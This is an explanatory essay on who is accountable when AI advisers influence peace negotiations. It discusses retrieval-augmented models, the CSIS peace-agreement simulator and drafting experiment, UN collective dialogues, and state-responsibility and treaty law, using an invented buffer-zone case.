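# Who is accountable when AI advice shapes a peace settlement

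## How an AI adviser enters a peace negotiation

Governments, armed groups and mediators have long brought advisers to peace negotiations, including lawyers, officers and people who know the terrain. In the last few years, some have also begun to consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems to analyse a conflict, suggest terms or draft text. An AI system in this role is an AI adviser. It doesn't make decisions or sign agreements, but its recommendations, such as a draft clause, a ranking of options or a forecast of what one side will accept, can shape the terms of a ceasefire, an interim arrangement or a full peace agreement. Those terms can determine whether civilians live or die, and it is unsettled who should answer for a recommendation that leads to deaths.

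It is hard to know how often negotiators use AI tools in official talks, because the talks are confidential and few people describe their methods. The firmer public accounts describe the use of AI for analysis and consultation. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024), the UN used language software in Libya and Yemen to sort opinions the public had given online. Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who teaches at Harvard Law School, told a session at Harvard's Belfer Center that he uses language models to analyse conflicts between people with different worldviews, and that users should assess the output critically. Neither account describes a signed agreement with terms written by AI.

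### Who takes part

The parties to a negotiation are the states or armed groups doing the fighting. Only they can stop it, so everyone else at the table, including the mediator, needs their consent to take part. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which an outsider helps two or more sides, with their consent, to develop agreements they can all accept. The outsider may be a UN envoy, a government, a regional organisation or a private body, and should treat the sides fairly and have no material interest in the outcome. A UN mediator is not strictly neutral, however, because he or she cannot endorse an amnesty for war crimes, even if both sides want one.

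Many settlements also rely on guarantors, outside states or organisations that agree to monitor or enforce the terms. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), from the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), cites Western Sahara, where Morocco and the Polisario Front agreed with a UN mission to keep their armed forces out of a strip 5 km wide.

Civil society (women's groups, religious leaders, trade unions, business associations) seldom has a seat in peace negotiations. In Guatemala in the 1990s, a Civil Society Assembly sent recommendations to the UN moderator and the two parties, who were free to ignore them. The United Nations warns mediators not to assume that the parties represent the wider public, but also accepts that ceasefire talks sometimes have to stay small to move fast. As a result, people who live along the front line are often absent when negotiators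 decide where the ceasefire line will run.

Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one". "Track two" covers unofficial contacts, such as workshops that a university or a charity runs for people close to each side. Track two contacts can lead to official agreements. The Oslo Accords of 1993, an official agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, grew out of an unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar. An idea from an AI adviser could take the same path, starting in a workshop with no minutes and reaching the official talks as a suggestion with no recorded source.

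Human experts already do the work that an AI adviser would help with. The HD Centre, a mediation organisation in Geneva, has a support team that advises mediators and parties in ongoing processes and helps draft security agreements, according to its *Ceasefires and security arrangements*.

### What the software does

A large language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt (whatever the user types in). Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system predicts well how a passage continues. The model then generates its reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of everything that came before. The reply is usually fluent and often accurate, but its fluency is not evidence that it is accurate. If a user asks about a road that the training text never mentioned, the model may omit the road or invent one.

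General training text may contain almost nothing about a particular district at war, so developers often add retrieval-augmented generation. Someone chooses a set of documents, and software splits them into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the system adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. A reader can then check the answer against its sources. However, the answer now depends heavily on the choice of documents. The system cannot retrieve a fact that none of them contains, and a fact deep in a logistics annex reaches the model only if the search step ranks its passage high enough.

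Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, says a mediation team could use such systems for tasks such as extracting each side's position from long verbatim records, finding common ground and simulating scenarios.

A scoring simulator has a narrower job: it estimates how each party would receive a draft. In a simple version the designers list the issues at stake, give each issue a weight for each party, score the draft issue by issue and add up. They compare the total with the party's acceptance threshold, the lowest value of a deal at which the party prefers it to its best alternative without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts 0.5 of its weight on territory, 0.3 on security guarantees and 0.2 on prisoners, and that a draft scores 40, 80 and 90 out of 100 on these. The total is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 62. With a threshold of 60, the forecast is that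 the government accepts. Shift 0.1 of the weight from guarantees to territory and the total drops to 58, so the forecast is now a refusal. Somebody had to choose those weights, or let a model estimate them. (The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, has built AI tools for working on peace terms.)

All this software produces advice. A decision is an act by which a person with authority commits a party or a mediator, such as tabling a text, accepting a clause or signing. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, points out that AI-generated knowledge matters little in a peace process unless the people involved accept and use it. He also argues that it is unwise to treat the machine and its users as separate, because mediators who cannot read all the data about a modern war come to depend on machines to sort it. Both points seem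 right. A recommendation has no force until somebody adopts it, but it may already have shaped the choice by putting one line on the map and leaving another off.

### From prompt to signed clause

No published account seems to trace a single AI recommendation from prompt to settlement, so anyone studying the route has to piece it together from UN guidance, prototypes and the ordinary behaviour of the software.

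An AI adviser begins to influence a peace negotiation through the choice of its documents, before anyone types a question. For example, the developers of Akord.ai, a chatbot about Sudan from the NGO Conflict Dynamics International, trained it on 1,500 documents, with a particular focus on past peace agreements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that its recommendations clearly reflect the NGO's own method, which relies on power-sharing and compromise. Jonas Horner, who worked on earlier Sudanese negotiations, blamed the present war partly on armed groups that had fought their way into negotiations to get a share of power. In late 2024 the chatbot was used only to inform people, not to draft terms. The supplier, meaning whoever builds, adapts or sells the tool, can make changes at this step, and sometimes the customer can too. Akord.ai has made its training data public, but a tool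 that runs on a delegation's private files would at best leave an internal index of its sources.

Then somebody writes the prompt, and its wording influences the result. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy, has described asking a model for a draft agreement and then asking how the draft could better reflect Russia's position. He did not specify whether he had done this in the talks with the United States on Ukraine, according to *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report by Gândul.

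The same prompt can produce different answers, because most systems choose among likely continuations partly at random. The user can also reword the prompt, run it again and keep the answer they prefer. Prompts and answers normally stay in the user's chat history, and perhaps on the supplier's servers, until someone deletes them or a retention period ends. An investigator trying to reconstruct an answer a year later would also want the exact version of the model and the passages it had retrieved, but ordinary users rarely save either.

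The mediator will often read an adviser's memo and never see the AI's raw output. The adviser can correct the text, cut it, add a map or drop the caveats. This is the first point at which a knowledgeable person ought to catch an error, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it or to stop looking for such evidence, can let the error through. The memo then goes into the files, quite possibly with no note of which sentences a machine wrote. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a research prototype that automates part of this step by using a language model to prepare the sides before they meet and generate a report for the mediator.

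The mediator decides whether any of this advice becomes a proposal. UN DPPA allows mediators to offer anything from options and "bridging proposals" on a difficult issue to a full negotiating text, but it urges care with a full text because the parties have to feel that the agreement is theirs. The United Nations likewise tells mediators to help the parties generate ideas while "ensuring they can claim credit for agreements reached". This is sensible diplomacy, but it makes the AI's influence harder to trace, especially when the mediator is skilled. An idea that went from a model to a memo to the mediator may be seen as the parties' own by the time they sign.

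The parties can change anything during the bargaining. A drafting committee with members from the parties may turn points of agreement into text during the talks, and a negotiation record keeps the sides from going back on what they have settled. For clauses about territory, the parties must also agree on the type, scale and source of the maps, and UN DPPA recommends a common planning map that the teams update with verified information. In some talks, the parties close each topic as they settle it. In others, every topic stays open until the whole package is ready, so a delegation can still reopen a line on the last night, at the risk of losing everything else. The record shows what the sides agreed, but it doesn't necessarily show which person or AI system first suggested a sentence, and the confidentiality rules that the parties set at the outset may keep outsiders from reading it.

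Once the parties sign the agreement, only they can amend it. The signed agreement, with its annexes and maps, is the best-preserved document from the negotiation, and the UN publishes many such agreements online.

People other than the negotiators usually implement the settlement, partly so that nobody reopens the bargain. Monitors, joint commissions and local commanders interpret the clause, and where the wording leaves room they can soften it, for example by letting ambulances through. They also write patrol and incident reports, so the records are likely to cover the harm in much more detail than the prompt given to the AI.

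### An invented case: the closed crossing

In a hypothetical case, a government and an armed group are negotiating a ceasefire with the help of a mediator. The mediator's team uses an AI adviser, a language model that retrieves material from earlier agreements, military maps and reports from the front to answer questions. A team member asks it where to put a buffer zone, a strip that neither side's soldiers or equipment may enter. The model proposes a line. The team member puts it in a memo, the mediator adopts it, and both parties sign. The line closes a town's only crossing, which did not appear in any of the model's documents, and 30 civilians die as a result.

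Missing the crossing is an ordinary mistake that a human drafter could also have made, even though people who draft ceasefires know to look for it. UN DPPA encourages mediators to consult local communities about the separation of forces. The *Ukraine Drafting Notes* from PILPG, a group of lawyers who advise on peace agreements, suggest that the parties agree on humanitarian access and safe passage for civilians inside a demilitarised zone. The ceasefire toolkit from GCSP (2025), a security-policy centre in Geneva, covers drawing the line in one section and humanitarian corridors and civilian safety in others.

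The case deliberately leaves open whether the adviser told the mediator that a model had drawn the line, whether the supplier had warned that the collection was incomplete, and whether anyone had time to telephone the town. The answers may well change who is accountable.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. In the invented case, the actor could be the mediator and the forum could be the organisation that appointed her. She would have to explain why she adopted the line. The organisation could ask what she had checked, judge whether her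 conduct was adequate, and decide whether to keep her in the post.

The consequences can be informal, and bad press may be enough. They need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave the penalty to others. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes several valuable practices. If the mediator's office published its prompts, that would be transparency, which gives a forum information to examine but obliges nobody to answer. Asking the townspeople before the signature would have been consultation. It might have saved all 30 lives, but it would not count as accountability, which in this sense concerns past conduct. The mediator's power to stop using the tool is a form of control, which is a broader concept than accountability.

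Accountability also differs from three things that people mean by "responsibility":

- Causal responsibility is about what made a difference to the outcome. The model's output did, and so did the gap in the documents, the memo, the adoption and the signatures.
- Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which normally requires that a person knew enough, or should have known, and had enough control. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap here, a harm for which nobody meets that standard.
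- Legal responsibility exists where a rule of law makes someone liable or guilty, and it varies with the jurisdiction and with any immunity the person enjoys.

A person can be accountable without being to blame, as when a minister answers to parliament for a clerk's error. Software can be a cause of the deaths without being an actor in Bovens's sense, because his actors are individuals and organisations. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites the political scientist Olsen (2015), for whom accountability includes establishing the facts and "assigning causality and responsibility". A forum that looked into the 30 deaths would therefore still have to consider causality and responsibility before reaching a judgement.

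A forum trying to assign responsibility would soon run into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for what. He describes four ways around it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold the top official to account, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the last far more adequate morally. It also most needs a record of who did what, and records of the early steps between the AI prompt and the settlement clause are the least likely to survive.

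## What has been built and used so far

### A negotiator's claim

In late November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev told journalists in Moscow that AI "certainly helps in preparing for negotiations". He described asking a model for a draft agreement, then asking how the draft could better reflect Russia's position and concerns. He was at AI Journey, a conference organised by Sberbank, a Russian bank that has its own language models. The Russian state agency TASS reported his remarks, and Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* quotes them at length in English.

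Dmitriev also said that Russian models could do more than order books and summarise ideas, and could help to prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", according to Prime's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). But he insisted that users must verify the results every time, though he didn't explain how, and said that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world". The day before, Putin had warned against "thoughtless delegation of authority", according to Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026).

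Dmitriev did not name the model. His praise for Russian models suggests it was one of those, but APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) notes that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American chatbot. This matters because a foreign supplier may keep whatever a delegation types into its model.

News organisations disagree about whether he was describing his own work. *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement*, from the Ukrainian agency UNN, connects his remarks directly to an agreement with Ukraine. TSN's *Спецпосланець Путіна розкрив, як використовує ШІ для угод та переговорів*, relying on the independent Russian outlet Important Stories, reports that he uses AI to prepare for talks and draft agreements, but doesn't tie this to the Ukraine talks. Minval Politika's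 *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам* and Defence24 both report that he didn't say whether he had used Russian models to prepare for negotiations.

The Russian wording favours the cautious reading. In the passage that APN reproduces, Dmitriev uses the impersonal *mozhno* ("one can") to say that one can type this in and ask the next question. His example is "some diplomatic agreement", and he doesn't mention Ukraine there or in the words that UNN quotes. In these quotations he recommends a technique but doesn't say whether he has used it, or on what text.

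Dmitriev's remarks still matter because of his role. Gândul describes him as one of the Kremlin's main channels to Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, the American envoys, who had met Putin on 12 November. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had just resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi after a nine-month break, with ceasefire conditions and territory on the agenda. Gândul also recalls the 28-point plan that the United States outlined a year earlier. Reuters reported at the time that Russians had written the underlying document and passed it to American officials. Gândul doesn't suggest that AI had any part in that document, but the episode shows how one side's draft can become the text that everyone else has to respond to, and Dmitriev says AI is good for that sort of drafting.

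### The CSIS simulator

Much more is public about the research prototypes from the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The lab's peace agreement simulator runs in a web browser. CSIS's description of it does not name any delegation that has used it in talks.

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes how the team built the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*. They collected peace proposals published since January 2024, including Ukraine's official Peace Formula and plans from experts and third countries. They then used AI-assisted content analysis to reduce these to 20 items in four categories: territory and sovereignty, security arrangements, economic conditions, and justice and accountability. The simulator contains the full list. Many of the items are opposites. For example, Ukraine can renounce its ambition to join NATO or receive membership,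 and Russia's frozen assets can go back to Russia or pay for Ukraine's reconstruction.

A user drags items into a draft. Symbols under each item show whether each of four stakeholders (Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe, meaning the EU and the UK) supports it, opposes it or might negotiate. A chart beside the draft shows how acceptable the whole package is to each of them. If it falls short for any of them, the user can press "Optimize Draft", and the software highlights the items most likely to help. The simulator is then making a recommendation, since it favours some terms over others.

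The symbols are based on two scores from 0 to 10. Satisfaction measures how far an item meets a stakeholder's core interests, and negotiability measures how willing the stakeholder is to compromise on it. A government might dislike a clause (satisfaction 2) but be open to bargaining over it (negotiability 7). The scores came from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, so they are outsiders' estimates of what governments want.

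Experts disagree, and some give consistently higher marks than others. CSIS says it used Bayesian item response theory to adjust for this. These models, which grew out of educational testing, assume each mark depends on both a hidden quantity, such as how well a clause really suits Russia, and the habits of the person marking. The analyst starts with a rough assumption about both, updates it with the marks, and gets a range of plausible values. This can correct for one unusually harsh marker, but not for a mistaken belief about the Kremlin that all the experts share. The simulator's legend lists satisfaction, negotiability and the threshold without a margin of error for any of them.

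CSIS expects the stakeholder to abandon the talks if the total score falls below the acceptance threshold described in the previous section. CSIS doesn't say how the software combines the scores of separate items into that total, so any worked example has to assume a rule.

Suppose the rule is a plain average. In an invented example, experts score Ukraine's satisfaction with a draft's two items at 6 and 4, so the average is 5. If Ukraine's threshold is also 5, the draft just passes. But if the experts were too optimistic about the first item and its true value is 4, the average falls to 4 and the deal fails. This two-point error on one item changes the forecast from peace to more war. In a ten-item draft, the same error would move the average by only 0.2, so errors of this size matter most in short drafts that score close to the threshold.

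Averaging also lets a high score on one clause offset an unacceptably low score on another. Adding a third item with a score of 9 to the failing draft raises the average to (4 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 5.7. The draft passes again, though Ukraine likes the other two clauses no better than before. A real government might well refuse the whole package because of one clause on territory. If the software instead required every item to reach 5, even the original draft would have failed. Whether a gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another is a political judgement, and the designers of a tool like this make it when they choose the formula.

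CSIS does not treat affected civilians as a separate stakeholder. It explains its choice of four stakeholders by the role of the two warring states and the need for Western powers to guarantee and implement a settlement, which is a fair description of who can block a deal. Some of the 20 items concern civilians directly, such as the return of deported Ukrainians, including kidnapped children. But people near the front, under occupation or in exile have no score or threshold, so no draft can fail because they find it intolerable. If front-line residents were scored and a draft got 2.5 from them, below the threshold, the present chart could still show all four stakeholders above it.

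A defender of the design could reply that governments speak for their citizens, and that somebody would have to invent the civilians' scores. That reply is weaker for people under occupation, whom their own government can hardly consult. An extra row for civilians also wouldn't fix the simulator's lack of detail. It covers peacekeeping forces and demilitarised zones in a single item, with no map, so it could not represent the crossing in the invented case.

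### When a model fills in the survey

The Futures Lab also gave its survey to a language model. For CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025), researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as each of the national leaders. The information they gave it was mostly news articles from several countries. They asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers.

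The model's average answers partly matched the experts' view. Both put NATO membership out of reach for now and treated formal recognition of Russia's occupation as a red line. But the model's answers portrayed Moscow as far less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than most of the experts did, and treated Western commercial access to Ukrainian resources as close to a red line. They also ruled out releasing Russia's frozen assets, which the experts saw as something to trade.

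Asking one model 1,000 times is closer to measuring one opinion precisely than to polling 1,000 people. The repetition averages out random variation between replies, but it doesn't remove any slant in the model or the articles, because that slant is present in every reply.

CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* applied the survey to the Trump administration's plan, again with a language model as a second judge, and some of the results look different this time. The model's answers left more room for bargaining over NATO than the experts' did, and were very positive about large Western investment in Ukrainian resources. The two results on resources may be compatible, if one describes Moscow's likely reaction and the other the overall appeal of the clause. But a negotiator who read only one of these articles would get a different idea of what "the AI" recommends than one who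 read only the other. CSIS describes the series as drawing on "an AI model trained on historic peace negotiations", but the method described in its October article uses a general-purpose model with prompts and news reports. A negotiator would want to know which it was when deciding how much weight to give the result.

### The drafting experiment

Historic agreements are central to *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a separate CSIS study by Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen from February 2025. The study used retrieval-augmented generation on two collections of documents. One held the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program compiled. The other held 79 articles from major news outlets about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, which the CSIS lab gathered with Ukrainian researchers. The study ran commercially available language models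 on Donovan, a data platform from Scale AI.

Reynolds and Jensen questioned the model in stages because they believed vague questions would produce vague answers. They first asked what the old agreements had in common. The output listed security guarantees, monitoring, timetables and a clear agenda, which fits the academic literature fairly well. They then asked for the main points of the 79 articles and, to guard against confirmation bias, for anything that might obstruct a deal. After that, they asked for three peace agreements of increasing ambition. They judged the most ambitious one unfavourable to Ukraine and asked for another.

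| Draft | Territory | Security and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Russian forces withdraw; competing claims stay unresolved | Immediate ceasefire; no guarantees and no international monitoring |
| Moderate | Russian forces withdraw; Ukraine recovers some but not all of its prewar land | Buffer zone, international monitoring, nonaggression pact, Ukrainian neutrality |
| Comprehensive | Russia leaves the disputed territories and recognises Ukraine's borders | Mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia; cooperation against terrorism |
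| Revised for Ukraine | Much the same as the comprehensive draft | No defence pact; Ukraine stays "nonaligned" but may join NATO later |

Either delegation would reject all of these drafts on first reading. The minimal draft asks Russia to withdraw, which is a large demand after three years of full-scale war, and assigns no one to verify the withdrawal. The moderate draft removes Russian troops from Ukrainian territory yet leaves Ukraine without part of its land, and it's hard to see who would hold that land. The researchers report that the early output was inconsistent about territory and that they had to adjust their prompts to get coherent terms. They also noticed that the revised draft contradicts itself, since a country can't easily be both nonaligned and free to join an alliance.

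The defence pact is the strangest of the terms, because it would have bound Ukraine to defend the state that had invaded it. Reynolds and Jensen don't trace where it came from. One guess is that it came from the collection of documents the model drew on. Most wars since 1989 have been civil wars, and the agreements that end them often merge the two sides' forces into one army, which makes sense when both sides must share a state. A model that draws on such texts for a war between two states might produce something like a joint defence. If that guess is right, the choice of documents introduced a term that no one had asked for.

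The researchers disliked the pact and prompted the model for terms closer to Ukraine's interests, and the pact disappeared. Dmitriev's second question works the same way in the opposite direction. Such requests are ordinary, and delegations have always paid lawyers to tilt a draft, but they make "the AI proposed this" a poor description of the result. People chose the documents, decided the order of the questions, asked for three levels of ambition, repaired contradictions and rejected an outcome they considered bad for one side. The model produced the wording and at least one idea that surprised everybody. The nearest human comparison may be a minister who sends a speech back to the speechwriter until it says what she wants, and who answers for it even though she didn't write it.

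The comparison holds only if somebody can see that the draft was sent back for revision. Outsiders can discuss the change only because CSIS published the rejected version along with the revised one. CSIS also advises analysts to document their prompt sequences so that others can run alternatives. A delegation in the middle of a negotiation has little reason to do either. If it sent the mediator only the revised draft and called it the output of a model trained on 333 agreements, the mediator might mistake an advocate's text for neutral research.

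What counts as a mistake also depends on whom the AI adviser serves. CSIS warns that without precise prompts, such systems risk defaulting to compromises that suit neither the United States nor Ukraine, and it recommends prompts that keep the output in line with Ukraine's core interests. That is reasonable advice for Ukraine's side, but a mediator has to treat both sides fairly, so a lean toward compromise might be welcome and prompts that favour one party would be a mistake.

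CSIS acknowledges other limits. The output had little detail on how to monitor and verify a ceasefire, past agreements can't reflect current politics, and experts have to test every scenario. For civilians, the lack of detail is probably the most serious limit, because the details of implementation determine which roads stay open.

Other prototypes are known mainly from second-hand accounts. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist, mentions chatbots at CSIS that imitate leaders, including a "Xibot" for Xi Jinping, and an AI adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, trained only on US National Security Council documents since 1951. UNIAN also says that the Council took part in the CSIS project. That would bring the project closer to official use, but the claim remains unconfirmed, and CSIS's own description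 of its method doesn't mention the Council.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, a project outside the official talks used language models with people on both sides of the conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked on it with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each of these three communities held its own dialogue before a joint one, because trust was too low to begin together.

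Every round began with open questions on Remesh, an online platform. Participants answered anonymously, in their own languages, and voted on a sample of other people's answers. Software then used everyone's votes to estimate how each participant would have voted on the remaining answers.

The next step was to find the answers that both sides liked. The team used what researchers call bridging-based ranking, which rewards agreement across a divide. In its simplest version the software works out the share of each group that agrees with a statement and ranks the statement by the lowest of these shares:

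a_min(s) = the minimum, over all groups G, of a(s, G)

Here a(s, G) is the proportion of group G that agrees with statement s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people from one side and 20 from the other take part. One statement wins 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller, so it has 82% support overall but a score of 30%. Another wins 75% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller. It has 74% support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 70%. The rule keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, which was important because the organisers expected unequal numbers. They added a second method, adapted from the Community Notes feature on X, to recover statements that had support across the main divide but seemed to do badly with some small subgroup.

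A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then picked out the separate ideas in the top statements and rewrote them clearly, with an instruction to preserve the participants' own words. Human experts reviewed the text, and the participants voted on it. The joint process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region, and at least 84% of participants on each side supported each statement.

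That number is striking in the middle of a war, but the participants were peacebuilders who had agreed to talk to the other side. They were not negotiating borders, and the statements did not bind any government. Konya and colleagues call the work a case study and say they had little chance to run controlled comparisons, so nobody knows whether a skilled human facilitator would have reached the same result.

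The project compares well with the drafting experiment on authorship, though. The ideas came from people who live with the conflict, and participants could vote against the model's summaries of their views before anyone presented the wording as theirs. Those votes were counted separately for each side. The CSIS tools don't give civilians an equivalent chance to reject wording.

### Official use

In the official uses that someone has documented, AI mostly helps to gather opinions before the bargaining or to watch the front after it. The United Nations has the longest record. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 collective dialogues that the UN has run on Remesh since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. Some belonged to unofficial contacts. Others supported official diplomacy, as when Stephanie Williams, who led the UN's mediation in Libya, used one during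 ceasefire negotiations there. (Andrew Konya works for Remesh, so the count comes partly from the supplier.)

In a UN dialogue of this sort, the software groups and ranks what people say, and the envoy decides what to do with the results. The ranking can still influence a settlement: if it puts a demand for prisoner releases above a demand for open roads, the envoy may enter the talks thinking first about prisoners. But the envoy can know where that idea came from, which is harder with a clause in a memo.

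The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* summarises more recent examples from a session at the 2025 Stockholm Forum on Peace and Development. Allan Cheboi of Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, said that online platforms with AI features had let more than 6,500 Sudanese citizens, including some abroad, contribute to the civilian Tagadom process. Fadi Zaraket of the Doha Institute described language models for local dialects that had helped mediation in Yemen by catching nuances that general tools missed. Lisa Schirch, a co-author of the study with Konya, presented dialogues in Israel-Palestine and Afghanistan.

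John Jaeger, the chief executive of Hala Systems, said at the same session that his company's AI had supported ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine. The software combines satellite images with other data, and cryptographic checks are meant to show that nobody has altered the evidence. Errors in this monitoring could be dangerous, because a false report of a violation could restart the fighting and an undetected violation could leave a village exposed.

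These speakers all described their own projects, and the University of Birmingham helped to convene the session. The session summary includes no error rates and doesn't name any body that received or acted on Hala's reports. The accounts are good evidence that the tools exist and that people have tried them in real conflicts, but weaker evidence that the tools changed a negotiation.

The public record probably understates the use of AI in drafting relative to consultation, because drafting happens in confidential talks, while public dialogues have thousands of participants and organisers who want publicity. The size of the understatement is unknown. Stories that seem to document AI drafting need checking. For example, a July 2026 item about ChatGPT and a Gaza deal comes from The Shovel, a satirical site.

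## The view that those who sign are accountable

On the simplest view, the parties are accountable for the closed crossing because they signed the agreement, and the mediator answers for her own conduct in proposing the line. The AI adviser doesn't change this, on this view, because negotiators have always relied on people who know more than they do. If a minister gives up a valley because a staff officer misread a map, parliament questions the minister, and the minister is just as accountable if software misread it.

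The rules on consent support this view. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), someone who signs for a state normally needs "full powers", a document in which the competent authority designates "a person or persons" to represent the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need one. Nothing in that definition allows a government to give full powers to a language model, so a clause that a model wrote has no legal force until a person with authority accepts it.

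The clearest statements of this view predate AI advisers. The United Nations writes in its 2012 mediation guidance that the parties "have to make the decision to stop the fighting" and that solutions "cannot be imposed". The Special Court for Sierra Leone (2004) reasoned that mediators who aren't parties to a settlement don't "incur any obligation" from it. Putin and Dmitriev make a similar assumption about AI, that the authority and the duty to check stay with the user. Putin warned about "thoughtless delegation of authority", and Dmitriev insisted that users verify every result.

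Holding signatories fully responsible also leaves less room for excuses. If they could pass part of the blame to a model, every delegation would have a reason to consult one, and to prefer one that kept no logs. Full responsibility gives the people who can still refuse a clause a reason to ask whether anyone has contacted the town it affects. The rule also needs very little evidence, since the signatures are usually on the public record even when the prompts and drafts are gone.

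This argument strongly supports making signatories answer, but it gives less support for blaming them, since blame depends on whether they had a real chance to catch the error. It also assumes that some body can make them answer, and the law helps less with that than the view implies.

### Whose act is it in law?

Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the rules that decide whose conduct counts as an act of a state. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as existing law. A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and also breaches one of its international obligations. Three of the Articles matter most here:

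- Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as its ministries, army and courts, and the officials who work in them. A delegation of diplomats belongs here. Domestic law is the main guide to what counts as an organ, but a body that functions as one in practice can count too.
- Article 5 covers bodies that aren't organs but that the law empowers to use some governmental authority, for as long as they are using it. An example would be an institute that a statute authorises to negotiate prisoner exchanges.
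- Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a consultant whom the government tells to redraw the line in its favour.

The official who types the prompt is part of an organ, and the consultant who edits the output is following instructions, so neither case requires a legal theory of machines. A firm that only sells the software fits none of the three categories, though it may be liable in other ways.

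In the invented case, the government's signature is plainly an act of the state, but it is much less clear that signing breached any obligation, because no general rule of international law forbids a state to accept a badly placed buffer zone. If its soldiers later turned back an ambulance, the state might have breached its duty to protect life, and the soldiers are state organs under Article 4. The state is therefore more likely to be held responsible for what happened at the checkpoint than for signing the settlement. It may answer for the deaths, perhaps without anyone examining the choice of line, which is the part the AI influenced. The armed group is harder to hold responsible, because the Articles cover a rebel movement's conduct mainly when it becomes the government or founds a new state.

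For a UN mediator, the relevant rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). Under Article 6, what an agent does in that role is an act of the organisation. Agents include any person or entity that the organisation charges with carrying out, "or helping to carry out", one of its functions. That covers the mediator and the team member who wrote the memo. It might cover a company that the UN hires to run the AI adviser during the talks, but probably not one that only sells a licence. If a state lends the team a military cartographer, his work counts as the UN's under Article 7 if the UN has effective control over it.

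Under Article 8 of the 2011 text, the organisation remains responsible even for agents who disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions. If the UN had banned the use of chatbots in drafting ceasefires and the team member had used one anyway, the memo would still be the UN's act.

However, the International Law Commission acknowledges that several of the 2011 rules rest on limited practice and don't necessarily have the authority of the 2001 Articles. The 2011 rules also require a breach, and it's hard to name the obligation a mediator breaks by proposing a poor line that both parties then accept. A private mediation charity falls outside these rules because they cover only organisations established by a treaty or another instrument of international law.

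### Could bad advice undo the agreement?

A party that discovers the mistake may want to get out of the agreement. The Vienna Convention sets out the grounds for doing so, but it covers only written agreements between states. So we will assume for now that the invented war is between two states.

Error, under Article 48, is the most obvious ground. The state must have assumed that a fact or situation existed when it concluded the treaty, and that assumption must have been an essential basis of its consent. The test is what the state believed, regardless of where the belief came from, so an error that began with a model's false statement could count. If the model wrongly reported that the town had a second road, and the delegation would otherwise have refused the line, the state has an arguable case. A forecast such as "the other side will reopen the crossing by spring" wouldn't qualify, because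 it doesn't concern a fact that existed at the signing. A slip in the wording, such as a coordinate the model miscopied from an agreed map, calls for a correction and leaves the treaty valid.

Article 48(2) rules out many such claims. A state can't rely on an error if it "contributed by its own conduct to the error", or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible mistake. A delegation whose staff chose the documents, left out the road survey and wrote the prompt has contributed to the error. Even a delegation that only read the output would struggle to argue that it had no warning, because language models are widely known to make mistakes. That argument would be especially hard for a government whose envoy has told journalists that users must verify the results every time.

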